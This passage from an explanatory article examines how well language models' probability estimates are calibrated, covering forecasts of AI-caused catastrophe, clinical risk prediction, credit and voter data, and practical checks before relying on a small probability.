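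The forecasts for different horizons imply an average risk for each period between them. The AI-caused risk rises by 0.46 percentage points in the about 3.3 years from the end of the first 12 months to the end of 2030. That is an average of 0.14% a year, or 14 times the risk in the first year. The last column is the total risk minus the AI-caused risk.

| Period | AI-caused, per year | Other causes, per year |
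|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.11% |

The AI-caused risk could rise steeply, because AI systems are improving quickly. At a steady growth rate, it would have to multiply by about 2.8 every year to fit the first two forecasts. It would then reach almost 0.5% a year by the end of 2030, well above the 0.29% average for the next two decades, so the growth would have to stop and partly reverse.

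The other causes are harder to explain. Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids should not become six times as dangerous after September 2027 and then fall back. Some of the jump may come from timing, since a nuclear winter that began next summer might take more than a year to kill 10% of humanity. AI could also contribute to a war without being its proximate cause. And the difference between two medians is only a rough guide to any single model's forecasts. Even so, the 12-month and longer forecasts look inconsistent by perhaps a factor of three or more, and this check can't determine whether the former are too low or the latter too high.

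### The case for the forecasts and the objections

The institute's main argument is that the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench. Similarly, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports no statistically significant gap between bots and professionals in their latest contest. Models can also answer hundreds of questions about different horizons and levels of harm without tiring, and can answer them again every week.

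There is some direct evidence that models can estimate risk-related quantities. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of experts simulated by language models estimated how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But the models could see how other agents had done on the same benchmarks, and they were not estimating the probability of a rare event. Even the smallest of these errors, 1.6 points, is more than three times the 0.47% forecast for 2030.

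There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these forecasts against. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 independent one-year forecasts without an event to show that a stated 0.01% isn't too low. Waiting won't help much either, because if no catastrophe occurs by 2050, Opus 5 will have given that outcome 98.5% and GPT-6 Astra 92.5%, a difference too small to show which model was right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for historical records to supply its probability.

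Harford suggests a partial answer. AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, such as the loss of a thousand lives, which are common enough to observe. If models forecast these well, that would be a reason to take their forecasts of larger harms more seriously. However, 800 million deaths is 800,000 times as many as a thousand, and good calibration on small harms doesn't show how quickly the frequency of disasters falls with size over that range. Suppose a well-tested forecast gives the smaller disaster a 10% chance. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of size, the larger disaster has a chance of about 0.01%. If it is inversely proportional to size, the chance is about 1 in 8 million.

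Another objection is that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the last 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics this year. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September.

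A single event that happened after being given a 5% chance is weak evidence of miscalibration, and the other misses aren't independent, since faster progress than expected explains nearly all of them. Alexander adds that some experts see no special problem with forecasts of AI. But the misses matter for catastrophe forecasts, which depend on the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If these were the only two scenarios, an overall forecast of 0.3% would correspond to a 24% chance of rapid progress. Raising that chance to 50% would raise the forecast to 0.54%.

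The same problem has already affected a forecast meant for policy. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to match the team after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, existing models already did. A planner who relied on the 0.3% would have used a figure whose assumptions were partly out of date when the experts gave it.

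AIRO's conditional forecasts address this dependence. Each model's forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditioned on the best AI system in March 2027 scoring at the model's own 75th-percentile forecast for the capabilities index. That increase would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%. The conditional forecasts may be less reliable than the unconditional ones. Alexander writes that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago, and that new tests are under way.

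Human disagreement is at least as large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views discussed the risk at length. Afterwards, one group still put it at around 20% and the other at around 0.12%. The expert panel's median is therefore a useful comparison for the models, but it can't serve as the correct answer.

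### Medical risks

Hospitals know which patients died, so researchers can compare a model's risk estimates with outcomes. But *CURA* (2026) notes that studies of clinical language models mostly measure how well the models separate patients who had an outcome from those who didn't, with little attention to calibration. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it stays the same if every estimate is ten times too high.

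*GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* reports that GPT-4's estimates of the probability of death within 90 days had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.70 and 0.77 for two specialized models. The AUC measures how well the estimates rank patients by risk, not whether the probabilities are accurate. GPT-4's average estimate was 55.1% for patients who died and 31.5% for those who survived, so its overall average would match the death rate only if about 41% of the patients had died. The high average for survivors doesn't prove that GPT-4 overestimated their risk, since they may have been in real danger, but a doctor would need to rule out overestimation before giving such a figure to a patient.

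The direction of the error is clearer in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, where a GPT model predicted death too often. It correctly identified about 94% of the critically ill patients who died in the hospital but only about 22% of those who survived. If 100 of 1,000 patients died, a model with these rates would predict death for almost 800 patients and be right about 94 of them.

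Two studies report a calibration slope and intercept. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model's predictions of a complication of brain hemorrhage at three stages of treatment. The intercept was close to zero at the first stage. At the last stage, the intercept was −0.35 and the slope was 0.97, so a predicted risk of 35% corresponds to a true risk of about 28%. Judging by the reported error rates, the complication affected roughly 30% of patients.

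Overestimation was stronger in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, where models used about 2,200 questionnaires to estimate each student's chance of screening positive for depression. GPT had a calibration intercept of −0.95 and a slope of 0.89, and Gemini had an intercept of −1.21 and a slope of 1.04. For Gemini, a stated 50% corresponds to a true chance of about 23%. If the same calibration line held at low probabilities, a stated 5% would correspond to about 1.4%. Both models also overestimated risk in a second group of students. So did a logistic regression, with an intercept of −1.39, so the problem isn't unique to language models.

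All these models gave, or probably gave, risks that were too high. The two calibration studies found slopes close to 1, which suggests that the models leaned toward "yes" rather than hedged. But the outcomes were fairly common. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* comes closest to testing rare conditions, and its results were different. It used data on sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukemia, and in the sepsis and leukemia data far fewer patients had the outcome than did not. The models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. This overconfidence would lead to underestimates for many patients and overestimates for others.

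Correcting these probabilities did not always help with treatment decisions. The study measured their value to a doctor as a net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk above which the doctor treats. TP is the number of treated patients who needed treatment, and FP is the number who did not. At a threshold of 5%, treating one patient who needs it offsets treating 19 who do not. Platt scaling greatly improved the Brier scores, but for gastric cancer and leukemia it lowered the net benefit below that of the uncorrected probabilities, because it compressed all the patients' probabilities into a narrow range. If every patient's estimated risk were between 20% and 40%, for example, a doctor with a 5% threshold would treat everyone. Isotonic regression and a method based on the beta distribution kept the probabilities more spread out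 and did better.

Simulated patients, whose true risks are known, allow a cleaner test of rare-event predictions. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used them to test three networks pretrained on tables of data rather than on text. When 3% of patients truly had the event and the training data covered 3,000 patients, one network gave an average risk of only 2.3% to 2.4%. Its developers had set its temperature to 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme. The other two performed about as well as a standard statistical method designed for rare events. The study did not test language models, but it shows that a fixed setting chosen by a developer can affect a hospital's estimates of its smallest risks.

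### Credit, survey and voter data

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of language models as risk scorers, found that the models' errors often ran in one direction within a data set, but that the direction differed between data sets. The researchers converted rows from 31 data sets, on subjects such as finance, medicine and social surveys, into text. They asked four models a multiple-choice question about each person or case, without giving them labeled examples, and used the token probabilities of the answers as risk scores.

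GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 24 points, compared with 0.71 and 17 points for Llama-3.1-8B. On many data sets, the calibration curve stayed entirely above or below the diagonal, so the scores were too low or too high at every level. Ren and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Cruz and colleagues (2024) on US census data, in which tuned models were mainly overconfident. Adjusting the intercept might largely fix scores that are consistently too low or too high, but the direction of the adjustment would have to be found separately for each task.

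A model's success on one question was also a weak guide to its success on another. The researchers had the models predict other columns of the same tables, and for GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in AUC was between questions within the same data set rather than between data sets. A lender who has confirmed that a model predicts income well therefore can't assume that it predicts default well from the same data.

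In credit, model probabilities may not even rank loans well by risk. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tested three small open models on a set of loans, 80% of which were repaid. Their AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.67, while a conventional model trained on the lender's data reached 0.73.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated borrowers so that each probability a model gives can be checked against the true one. A program generates companies, decides which will default and describes each one in a short memo that omits some of the relevant facts. The true chance of default given the memo is known exactly. For example, a healthcare business with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing has a 12.3% chance of default. The models received 25 memos with known outcomes and then estimated the chance of default from a new memo.

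Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on simulated tasks, which let them compare the models' probabilities with exact answers. No test on real loans can do this, and the same method would work for companies with a 0.1% chance of default. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest average error on credit risk, measured as the extra log penalty compared with stating the true probability. GPT-5.6 Terra did best at predicting which papers reviewers would accept. This measure doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low. More labeled memos improved the credit estimates of Jev, a model built specifically to output probabilities.

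A well-calibrated probability can still mislead when someone uses it to compare groups, because errors that cancel across a whole population may not cancel within each group. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) estimated the race or ethnicity of voters. In Florida, GPT-4o's token probabilities were overconfident, with a calibration error of 16 points. A simple classifier trained on labels from a language model reduced the error to 3 points. Yet when the researcher used the classifier's probabilities to estimate gaps between racial groups, the uncertainty intervals contained the true gap in only 5 of 12 cases for turnout and income, and in none of 6 for party registration.

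### Checks before relying on a small probability

The easiest check is to calculate how large an error in the model's probability would change the decision. The $3 million safety system in the earlier example is worth buying if the probability of an accident is above 0.3%. If the model's estimate is 5%, the owner should buy the system unless the estimate is more than 16 times too high. If the estimate is 1%, an error of slightly more than threefold would reverse the decision, and errors of that size are plausible at such low probabilities. An estimate of 0.3% gives almost no guidance, because it is right at the threshold and a small error in either direction could change the decision.

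It also helps to ask what a probability is based on. A model that gives an estimate of 0.1% should be able to list similar cases, such as plants of the same type, with their years of operation and number of accidents, so that the user can check them. A record of 50 plant-years without an accident can't rule out an annual risk of several percent, so an estimate of 0.1% must be based on something else.

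Repeating a question can reveal unstable answers. *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy* presented each patient to GPT-4 models three times, and the answers about survival disagreed for 18% to 30% of patients. A more demanding check is to ask in separate chats for the probability that the event won't happen, its probability from each separate cause, and its probability over several time horizons, then see whether the answers are consistent. The comparison of yearly risks for AIRO is a check of this kind. Inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong, though consistency is weaker evidence that the answers are right.

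Risk assessors need to define an event as carefully as they estimate its probability. The expert panel that gave a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2050 gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% likelihood of catastrophic harm even with mitigation. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such harm would be above 70%. That figure could be alarming or could reflect overlapping categories, depending on which harms each question covered.

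The best way to check a model's probabilities is to compare them with outcomes for the same system on the same kind of question. A lender could test the model on 5,000 past loans that it can't have seen in training, using the same prompt, model version and number of runs as in normal use, and add up the default probabilities it gives. If they total 50 and only 10 borrowers defaulted, the probabilities are about five times too high on average. For an event with no such record, the user can redo the analysis with a probability ten times lower and ten times higher, and look for an option that is acceptable in all three cases.
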